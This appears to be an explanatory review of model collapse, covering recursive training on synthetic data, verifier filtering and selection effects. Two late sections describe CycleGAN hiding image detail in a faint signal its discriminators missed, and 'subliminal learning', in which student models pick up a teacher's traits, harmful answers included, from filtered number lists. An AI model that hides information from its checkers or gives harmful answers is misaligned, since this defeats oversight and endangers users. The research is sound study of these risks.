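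Shumailov and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of this effect, in work circulated in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. In *Position*, which disputes the popular account of model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that the models' perplexity on real text (a measure of how poorly they predict it) rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models wrote more of the text that the first model rated as likely, but also some that it would never have produced.

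Shumailov's team distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the data, from late collapse, in which it blends different kinds of data and its output bears little resemblance to the original. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error Shumailov's team identified. The first is the finite sample, as in the Gaussian example. The second is a model that can't represent the data, such as a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters. The third is training that fails to find the best fit.

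### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these experiments, each model's output replaced all the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that real text stays available on the web and synthetic text accumulates beside it. To compare the two arrangements, they trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated as many stories as the original collection contained. They then trained a new model either on these stories alone or on these stories and all the earlier data.

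When new stories replaced old ones, the error on held-out stories grew with the number of rounds. By the eighth round, one model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories accumulated alongside the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original collection, so the experiment shows that accumulation preserves whatever the first data contained, whether or not a person wrote it.

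Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on. To separate the two effects, the team let the replacement set grow at the same rate but filled it entirely with new synthetic stories. The error still rose, though more slowly.

Accumulation worked less well for an image model trained on the CelebA portraits. With replacement, the model ended up producing essentially one face. With accumulation, its error kept rising, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

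Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why old data helps. Let c be the expected error of a model fitted to one batch of real data. Each later batch contains answers generated by the latest model, with fresh noise added. The expected error of the nth model is

replacing the data: c × n

accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645), however many models follow. In an accumulated dataset, the nth batch is 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

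The value of c is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of examples in a batch. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, c is 0.1.

| Models trained so far | Error, replacing | Error, replacing with a growing synthetic set | Error, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
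| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

By the hundredth model, real data makes up only 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error has barely changed since the tenth. The error in the middle column grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so it has no upper limit. Earlier results of this kind for regression and Gaussians concerned only averages over many runs. Ott (2025) strengthened them in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, by proving that collapse occurs with probability 1 unless developers keep the old data or the amount of data grows fast enough.

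### What counts as collapse

The image model that stopped generating glasses collapsed by some definitions of model collapse but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues, including two researchers who worked on the accumulation experiments, found eight definitions in 28 papers.

| What the definition tracks | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | It rises catastrophically, it rises at all, or it rises without limit |
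| Shape of the distribution | Variety shrinks towards zero, whole kinds of data vanish or blend together, rare items vanish, or outputs appear that the real data would never contain |
| Value of more data | Extra data improves the model at a different rate than before |

Researchers have interpreted the same graph in opposite ways because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2 on the FFHQ portraits together with its own generated faces. Its error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Under either definition, a doubled FID is a serious loss of quality for anyone who wants to use the generator.

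*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises a different objection, which is that developers train one sequence of models and never see the average over many sequences. It therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single sequence ends up far from the truth. Let θ_T be the model's parameters after T rounds, θ* the true parameters and n the sample size. A model collapses if, for some distance δ above zero,

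limit as n → ∞ of (limit as T → ∞ of P(distance between θ_T and θ* ≥ δ)) = 1

By this definition, the Gaussian model with the corrected variance collapses, although its average variance stays at 1 throughout.

If each model copies the frequencies in a sample of D items from the previous one, the expected number of rounds until total collapse, when only one kind of item remains, is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Given that the web holds roughly a quadrillion tokens of text, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can disappear much sooner, like the birthday that may vanish in one round. The researchers expect that under realistic conditions average error won't grow without limit, but models will lose some rare data, though they don't know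 how much.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic, writing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is consistent with the regression result if collapse means any increase in error, since accumulation still leaves an error up to 64% higher than the first model's.

### Which models in a network collapse

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extended the analysis to any number of models. They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's outputs. In each round, every model with incoming arrows retrains on new data generated by the previous versions of the models that point to it. Anything without incoming arrows never changes and counts as a stable source. It may be a supply of real data or a model trained once on real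 data and then frozen.

Wu and colleagues divide each model's error by the error it would have if it had trained on the same amount of real data. If this ratio grows without limit, the model has collapsed. Under their assumptions, the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so does any model that learns from it, directly or through others. The rest do not collapse. They illustrate this with six models.

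| Model | Learns from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nothing | Stable sources |
| 3 | Models 1 and 2 | Does not collapse |
| 4 | Itself | Collapses |
| 5 | Models 2 and 4 | Collapses |
| 6 | Model 3 | Does not collapse |

Model 6 trains only on synthetic data, but all of it derives from stable sources. Model 5 collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because part of its data comes from model 4.

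In linear regression, if models 2 and 4 each supply half of model 5's data, model 5's fit is roughly the average of theirs. Half of model 4's error carries over to model 5, and therefore a quarter of its squared error. With the numbers used above, model 4's squared error reaches 10 by the hundredth fit, which contributes 2.5 to model 5's. If model 4 supplied only a tenth of the data, a hundredth of its squared error would carry over, but that contribution would still grow without limit. The theorem assumes that each source always supplies at least some fixed share of the data.

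A single model that trains half on real data and half on its own outputs does much better. It also inherits a quarter of the previous squared error each round, but real data has already reduced that error because it comes from the model's own previous round. The total settles at c/(1 − 1/4), or 1.33c. Real data can therefore stop errors from building up if it enters the loop where they build up. Model 5 receives stable data only after model 4's errors have grown, so that data only dilutes them.

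Adding one connection between models can make a whole network collapse. In another example, models 2 to 5 all learn, directly or indirectly, from model 1, which is frozen, and model 3 also receives real data. None of them collapses. If model 1 then starts to learn from model 2, the two form a closed loop with no stable source, and all five models collapse, even though model 3 still receives real data. In simulated regressions, the error ratios stayed below 5 without the added connection. With it, they passed 10 after a few rounds, and the largest exceeded 80 after 50 rounds.

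The team also ran this comparison with GANs, using MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. Each arrow carried 5,000 generated images per round for 50 rounds. The ratio of each model's FID to that of a model trained on real images fell and then levelled off in the stable network, but rose when the extra arrow was added. The proofs don't cover this experiment, since a GAN doesn't train on FID and each round started from the previous round's parameters. The results suggest that the rule extends beyond regression, though they cover only small images and 50 rounds.

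A network that avoids collapse can still spread mistakes. A frozen model counts as stable because its errors don't grow, but they don't go away either. If it wrongly gives Colin Merivale's birthday as 29 August, every model that learns from it may repeat that date. The proofs assume that all the models have the same target distribution and could represent it exactly, so they cover errors from random sampling but not a misconception that every model acquires from the same web pages.

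### How strongly models amplify each other's errors

In Wu and colleagues' regressions, a model does not amplify the errors it passes on. Other models may amplify them, and then a loop can be unstable even if every model in it keeps some real data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, October 2026) analyses this possibility.

In the setup used by Wei and colleagues, model i gives its synthetic data a weight of λ_i relative to its real data. A weight of 1 means equal amounts of each, and a weight of 4 means 80% synthetic. The share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j is w_ij. They start from a fixed point, a state in which retraining would leave every model unchanged, and work out whether the network returns to it after a small disturbance.

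Each model has an amplification factor, which limits how much it can magnify a disturbance in its synthetic data:

β_i = λ_i M_i / (α_i + λ_i(α_i − L_i ε_i))

M_i measures how sensitive the model is to changes in the models it learns from, and α_i measures how firmly its real data determines its parameters. ε_i is the largest gap between those models' outputs and its real data, and L_i describes how much such a gap can weaken the real data's effect on the parameters. If α_i is 1, M_i is 1.2 and L_iε_i is 0.2, the factor is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, when half the data is synthetic. When 80% is synthetic, the factor is 4.8/4.2, or 1.14.

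Wei and colleagues combine the factors and shares in a matrix D, whose entry for an arrow from model j to model i is β_i × w_ij. In the long run, repeated multiplication by D makes a disturbance grow or shrink each round by a factor equal to the spectral radius of D. They proved that small disturbances die out if this factor is below 1 and α_i exceeds L_iε_i for every model.

Suppose two models each have their own real data and take all their synthetic data from the other. The first model's factor is 2 and the second's is 0.4. A disturbance of size 1 in the second model can become 2 in the first after one round, and 0.8 in the second after another. The spectral radius is √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.89, so the loop is stable even though one model can double a disturbance.

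If the second factor is 0.6, a disturbance of 1 can come back as 1.2, and the spectral radius is √1.2, or about 1.10. The guarantee then no longer holds, but this doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, because the factors are upper limits and actual disturbances may grow less.

Wei and colleagues measured how far the guaranteed limit falls below the true limit in a four-node network simple enough for them to calculate the latter exactly. Each node learned equally from all four, including itself. One node passed on disturbances with a strength of 1.8, and the other three with a strength of 1. The matrix D gives every source the strength of the strongest one, so it guarantees stability only up to a synthetic share of 1/1.8, or 55.6%. The average strength is 1.2, and the network stays stable up to 1/1.2, or 83.3%.

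The figures of 0.89 and 1.10 are also cycle gains. A cycle gain is the geometric mean of the entries of D around a closed loop of arrows. The spectral radius is never smaller than the largest cycle gain, so one loop with a gain of 1 or more removes the guarantee for the entire network. A long loop is no worse than a short one with the same gain. But low gains in every loop don't ensure stability, because many weak loops together can produce a high spectral radius. In the four-node network with half synthetic data, the largest cycle gain was only 0.225, but the spectral radius of D was 0.9.

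The researchers also tested four pretrained image generators (two diffusion models and two related flow-matching models) on CIFAR-10. Raising the share of synthetic data worsened FID in every network, but by different amounts depending on the connections between models and their weights. Networks with shorter loops sometimes deteriorated less, but in a simpler test with points in eight clusters, short loops could make results worse.

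One of the four models in the cluster test was a GAN, and it was the least stable even when the models trained mostly on their own outputs. All four models did worse when the GAN was directly involved in the strongest loops. The decline was smaller in a similar network where it was less directly involved. Developers could therefore protect a network by giving more real data to its least stable model, or by weakening the loops that pass through that model, as Wei and colleagues suggest.

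Stability in this sense means only that the models return to their fixed point. That point may be far from the truth, and it usually differs from where each model would settle if trained alone.

### Models become more alike

When models start with different real data, training on each other's outputs makes their outputs more similar. Suppose one model's real photographs have an average brightness of 40 and another's have an average of 60. Each model trains half on its own photographs and half on the other's outputs, and exactly reproduces the average brightness of that mixture. If x and y are the average brightnesses of their outputs, then x = (40 + y)/2 and y = (60 + x)/2. The solution is x = 46.7 and y = 53.3, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 6.7.

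Wei and colleagues define a network's diversity as the variance between its models' average outputs, measured in features such as brightness. If influence is equal in both directions, every model has the same synthetic weight λ, and each model matches its training mixture, then

diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λμ₂)²

μ₂ measures how well connected the network is, and it is small when the models form groups with few links between them. In the two-model example, λ is 1 and μ₂ is 2, so diversity falls to at most a ninth. This is consistent with the gap falling to a third, because variance depends on the square of the gap.

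Convergence can be an improvement. If the correct average brightness is 50, each model's error fell from 10 to 3.3, because it learned indirectly from photographs it didn't have. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* similarly found, according to Wu and colleagues' summary, that models in a network where each learns from all the others can become both better and more alike. But if brightness of 40 and 60 reflected a real difference between two kinds of photograph, the exchange would erase most of that difference.

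To test the effect on images, Wei and colleagues gave one generator all ten CIFAR-10 categories and three others only a few each: cats and deer; dogs and frogs; and horses, ships and trucks. Diversity generally fell as the share of synthetic data increased, and it fell faster in more densely connected networks.

The exception was the network in which the models mainly reused their own outputs, where a larger share of synthetic data didn't reduce measured diversity because each model deteriorated in its own way. The measure can't distinguish models that specialise in different subjects from models that make different mistakes. It also compares only average features, so two models could look alike and still differ in the traits that distillation can pass on.

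## Filtering outputs through a verifier before retraining

Models that train only on each other's outputs drift because no outside information enters the loop. A verifier can supply some. In the generate, verify, retrain cycle, a generator answers many questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. The developers then train a new model on only the accepted answers, and that model becomes the generator for the next round. The verifier stays the same throughout, unlike one that trains alongside the generator.

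The cycle can help only if the generator sometimes produces better answers than its usual ones. To see whether one does, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network on 200,000 examples. Its task was to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. The network's first answer was right, meaning within 1% of the true values, for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time. But the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so something else had to pick out the good answers.

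### The quality threshold

Suppose a generator answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps each right answer with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. Feng and colleagues measure its quality by

p∗ = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Random selection is equally likely to keep a right answer or a wrong one, so it scores 0.5. A verifier that never keeps a wrong answer scores 1, even if it throws away many right ones.

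If a generator is wrong with probability p, and a verifier accepts a fraction φ of its right answers and ψ of its wrong ones, the accepted data contains right and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. The two are equal when the generator's error rate is p∗. With unlimited synthetic data, a simple classifier trained on the accepted answers provably becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p∗, because most of those answers are right, and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. For example, 1,000 answers from a generator that is wrong 60% of the time include about 400 right and 600 wrong ones, so the verifier must accept right answers at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones for the classifier to become accurate.

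| Verifier | Keeps right answers | Keeps wrong answers | p∗ | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 400 | 600 |
| Weak | 90% | 45% | 0.67 | 360 | 270 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 400 | 0 |

The weak verifier lets through nearly half of the errors, but that is good enough here.

Feng and colleagues then tested deliberately weakened verifiers on the eigenvalue task. Each kept every right answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic answers, 50 times the generator's own training data, did worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The model trained on filtered answers matched the generator at a p∗ of about 0.65, where the verifier let through 54% of the wrong answers.

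They describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts. The match is loose, since an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. This is probably because wrong answers to a yes-or-no question all agree, while wrong eigenvalues are scattered, so right answers can prevail without being in the majority.

More data doesn't always make up for a weak verifier. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

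A stronger model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. When they kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, a model trained on them beat one trained on every human summary. They also selected summaries using the probabilities that a fine-tuned Llama-3 gave them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones, and Llama-2's selections from its own summaries did better than either. The measured values of p∗ predicted this order before any retraining. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from, and point out that the additional articles also brought in new information.

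### What repetition changes

Feng and colleagues' threshold applies to a single round. If each new model exactly reproduces the accepted answers, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by φ/ψ. The weak verifier in the table doubles them, so the share of right answers rises from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. With enough rounds, any verifier that is more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one is good enough, as long as the generator is sometimes right.

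*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for an idealised version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO. If the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, errors eventually disappear, and random noise affects only how long this takes. If it accepts both equally often, the model learns nothing. If it accepts wrong answers more often, they come to dominate the model's outputs. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the direction of learning changed at the predicted point.

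Other experiments found a wide tolerance for random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the highest average reward on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier's error rate was 5% for each kind of error and 0.851 when it was 40%, though most settings had only one run. The tolerance depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

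### Convergence to the verifier's centre

Random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer, but a verifier may also be wrong in a consistent direction. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this case with linear regression. Their generator predicts a number y from a list of inputs x, using coefficients θ that it estimates from data. The verifier has a centre, θ_c, which is its own estimate of the coefficients, and accepts a generated pair if

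|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true coefficients. A smaller radius r makes the verifier stricter. The generator never receives θ_c or r, only the pairs that passed.

An illustration with one dimension and invented numbers shows the effect. Measurements of some quantity have a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The verifier accepts everything between 95 and 115, so its centre is 105 and its bias is 5. A model with an estimated mean of m generates numbers around m with the same standard deviation, and the next estimate is the average of the accepted ones. If there are enough of them for chance to play no part,

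new m = m + 10 × (f(a) − f(b)) / (F(b) − F(a))

where a = (95 − m)/10, b = (115 − m)/10, f is the height of the standard bell curve and F is the area under it to the left.

Suppose two developers start from different small samples and first estimate 100 and 110. After one round, their estimates are 103.6 and 106.4. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 2.9, which is the reduction in variance. But the first developer's estimate was exactly right and is now off by 3.6, because the filter cut off more numbers below 100 than above it.

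Yi and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula. With n₀ real measurements and n₁ accepted synthetic ones, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

σ² × (m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₂/n₁)

σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. The other quantities describe what the filter does to the output of a model that starts at the true mean: m₁ is the shift in the average, m₂ is the fraction of the variance that remains, and m₃ measures lopsidedness. An unbiased verifier that accepts 90 to 110 has an m₁ and m₃ of 0 and an m₂ of 0.29. If n₁ is very large, it lowers the expected squared error from σ²/n₀ to 0.085σ²/n₀. The verifier centred on 105 has an m₁ of 0.36, which adds 12.7 to the squared error no matter how much data there is.

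Repeating the cycle brings every model to the verifier's centre. The table shows the results for a model that starts at 94, with the same verifier and with a looser one with the same centre.

| Round | Accepts 95 to 115 | Accepts 85 to 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 102.0 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 104.1 | 99.3 |
| 3 | 104.7 | 100.7 |
| 5 | 105.0 | 102.5 |
| 10 | 105.0 | 104.3 |
| 20 | 105.0 | 104.9 |

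Once the estimate is 105, either filter removes equal amounts from both sides, and the average of the accepted numbers is again 105. Strictness affects only how fast the estimate gets there. Near 105, each round shrinks the remaining distance to about 29% of its previous value with the strict filter and about 77% with the loose one. Yi and colleagues proved more generally that a regression model converges to θ_c as long as the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Unfiltered retraining doesn't move the estimate toward a fixed value, so a larger synthetic sample can limit the drift but not correct an earlier error.

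With the loose filter, the model is closest to the truth after three rounds and then moves away from it. A developer who doesn't know the true mean can't tell when to stop. The final error of 5 is smaller than the initial error of 6, but only because the starting point was poor. The average of n₀ real measurements has an expected squared error of 100/n₀, compared with 25 at the verifier's centre. Running the cycle to its end therefore helps on average only if the developer started with fewer than four measurements. If the verifier's bias were 1 instead of 5, running the cycle to its end would help on average with fewer than 100 measurements.

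With an unbiased verifier, the estimate reaches the true value over repeated rounds, but not in a single round, even with unlimited synthetic data. A filter with a limit on only one side has no centre for the estimate to settle at. If the verifier accepted everything above 95, the estimate would eventually exceed any value. Similarly, a checker that rejects answers for being too short but never for being too long could make answers grow longer without limit.

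### Digits and summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested the cycle on handwritten digits from MNIST. The generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and turn the codes back into images. It started with only 500 real digits. After each round, the checker, a discriminator, rated how realistic the generated images were, and the researchers retrained the generator on only the top 10% for each digit.

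When the filter was a discriminator trained on all 60,000 real digits, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 digits scored a better 17.56. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly and lost variety. Discriminators trained on fewer real digits helped less, and with the weakest, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

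The gains came from real images that only the discriminator had seen. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved the generator but still prevented the collapse that occurred without a filter.

A second measure, the negative ELBO, is a loss that estimates how poorly the generator accounts for unseen real digits. It improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened and ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real digits. Adding more synthetic images per round sped up the early improvement but led to nearly the same final value, as the theory predicts. FID kept improving while this loss got worse. The discriminator selected for sharp, realistic digits, so the generator's images could pass the filter without covering all the ways people write digits.

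For text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of a news-summary collection. In each round, the model summarised the articles, and they retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Its score on new articles rose at first and then levelled off within the 15 rounds. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value. The filter used the human summaries as ground truth in every round, so this experiment does not show how a language model fares with a biased verifier.

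### When a stricter filter does worse

Yi and colleagues fix the number of accepted samples in their theory, but in practice a stricter filter accepts fewer. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied the effect of this reduction, using a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly. They proved that when developers retrain only some of a model's parameters, as they often do to save computing, tightening the filter can first lower the error and then raise it.

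Sheen and Zhou found the same pattern in a test on pairs of sentences that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. A linear model fitted to 2,048 pairs generated scores for other pairs, with random noise added. The verifier accepted a generated score if it was close enough to the human one. Retraining on the accepted scores worked best with a moderately strict filter, whether it updated all the parameters or half of them. When they held the number of accepted scores constant, a strict filter did best, which suggests that strict filters had done worse mainly because they left less data. Noise in the human scores may also have affected the results.

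A moderate amount of noise in the generated scores worked better than very little. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, the verifier has no better alternatives to choose from. The filter then mainly selects questions the model already answers well, and retraining on them teaches it little. For language models, the corresponding setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

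### Loss of variety through selection

Many filters rank outputs instead of just passing or failing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges a favourite, and the public training set JourneyDB contains only these enlarged pictures.

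In their model of this process, a person chooses among K outputs, and the chance of choosing output x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K, where r is the score. The next generator trains on the chosen outputs. When K is very large, each round changes the probability of x to

new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the generator's outputs)

Suppose a generator writes correct proofs in two styles, equally often, and one style scores 0.1 higher because it is slightly shorter. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter style by e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 50 rounds, the odds are about 148 to 1, and the other style makes up less than 1% of the output, even though the verifier has made no mistake about correctness.

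Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary. The process therefore removes the variation it depends on, and ends when all the remaining outputs share the highest score. Outputs that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions, so in principle a pass-or-fail verifier that treats all correct answers alike would not reduce the variety among them. Reinforcement learning can still reduce it. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, even with a perfect verifier.

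To test the theory on images, Ferbach and colleagues retrained a generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and they used a score to select 2,500 to keep. When the score was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose. This score wasn't designed to favour any category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the proportions of the categories became steadily more uneven. Yi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by selecting the best images of each digit separately, since the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated.

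Real data limits the narrowing. When Ferbach and colleagues gave real photographs two-thirds of the weight in each round, the categories stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose for a time and then levelled off. But in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not stop malicious users from steering the generator with deliberately misleading choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to cases where people's preferences change in response to what the generator shows them. The highest-scoring outputs then change from round to round, and the generator and its users can drift together while variety still declines.

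## Patterns that pass between models without being noticed

A filter removes only the faults its verifier measures, so outputs can pass and still contain unintended patterns. CycleGAN, an image translator, produced realistic maps that contained a nearly invisible record of the photographs they came from. Language models have also picked up preferences, and even harmful behaviour, from lists of numbers written by other models.

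### CycleGAN's hidden signal

CycleGAN turns one kind of picture into another without needing matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, check that the results look real. A further loss measures how much a picture changes when it is translated and then translated back:

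cycle loss = |G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y|

The hope was that this loss would make each map show the same streets and buildings as its photograph.

The two requirements conflict because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Suppose two photographs differ only in the colour of a roof. The correct map is the same for both, but if F produces the same map, G can't recover the colour. To bring the loss to zero, F has to produce two different maps that both pass the discriminator as ordinary maps. A difference too faint to see meets both requirements. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and each could store one bit by being raised a single brightness level or left alone. That comes to about 24 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph.

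Chu and colleagues noticed the effect on a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet G restored the dots precisely. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way did not show this pattern.

They then altered the maps to test whether G depended on the pattern. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more gradually across the picture had much less effect, so most of the information was in the fine detail and not in the visible map.

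In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into two different places on a grass field in a photograph and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

G had also adapted to the signal. The researchers could make it produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an arbitrary map, and the pattern it needed became fainter as training went on. The gradient of the shared loss passes through both generators, so training adjusts F to store more detail in a form that G can use, and adjusts G to respond to smaller traces of it.

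The discriminators probably failed to stop this for two reasons. First, each receives one picture at a time, so the map discriminator can't compare a map with the photograph it came from. Second, trained discriminators miss some flaws. A perfect one would reject the generated maps even without seeing the photographs, because real maps lack the pattern. Chu and colleagues didn't test what their discriminators could detect, so this explanation is an inference.

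The experiment supports only the conclusion that two models trained towards a common loss may cooperate in ways that their checkers do not detect. In this case the loss directly rewarded recoverable detail, and neither network needed anything like an intention to conceal it. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the detail it leaves out, so that the generators would rely less on hiding it in the picture.

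### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

In the experiment, researchers give a teacher model an instruction, such as to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything other than a list of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal.

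According to Nature Asia's press summary *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time after training on numbers from that teacher. The figure was 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers doesn't explain the effect by itself. The preference also passed through computer code.

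The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. The student also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who was fed up with their husband.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the experiment with number lists and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

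| Trait | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after | Llama, before training | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Gives malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Harmful behaviour transferred about as strongly as the owl preference in Qwen, but hardly at all in Llama. The preferences varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points for owls in Qwen and 22.5 points in Llama. The rate of malicious answers in Qwen varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

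The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on number lists from each of the three models. They even selected the lists that best fitted the trait according to the student's probabilities. Students trained on lists from their own model preferred owls 7% to 29% of the time, while students trained on lists from another model did so at most 2.1% of the time. Qwen gave malicious answers 45% of the time after training on lists from a malicious Qwen, but no student trained on lists from a different model did so more than 0.9% of the time. Changing the student should have mattered less if the numbers contained a message that any capable model could decode.

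### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a single small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A simplified version shows why. Let the student start at parameters θ₀, and let the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, a small distance away. For a given input, let J be the table of slopes that describes how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

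step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's displacement is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. If the student starts from different parameters, its slopes and outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the overlap is no longer a square and may be negative.

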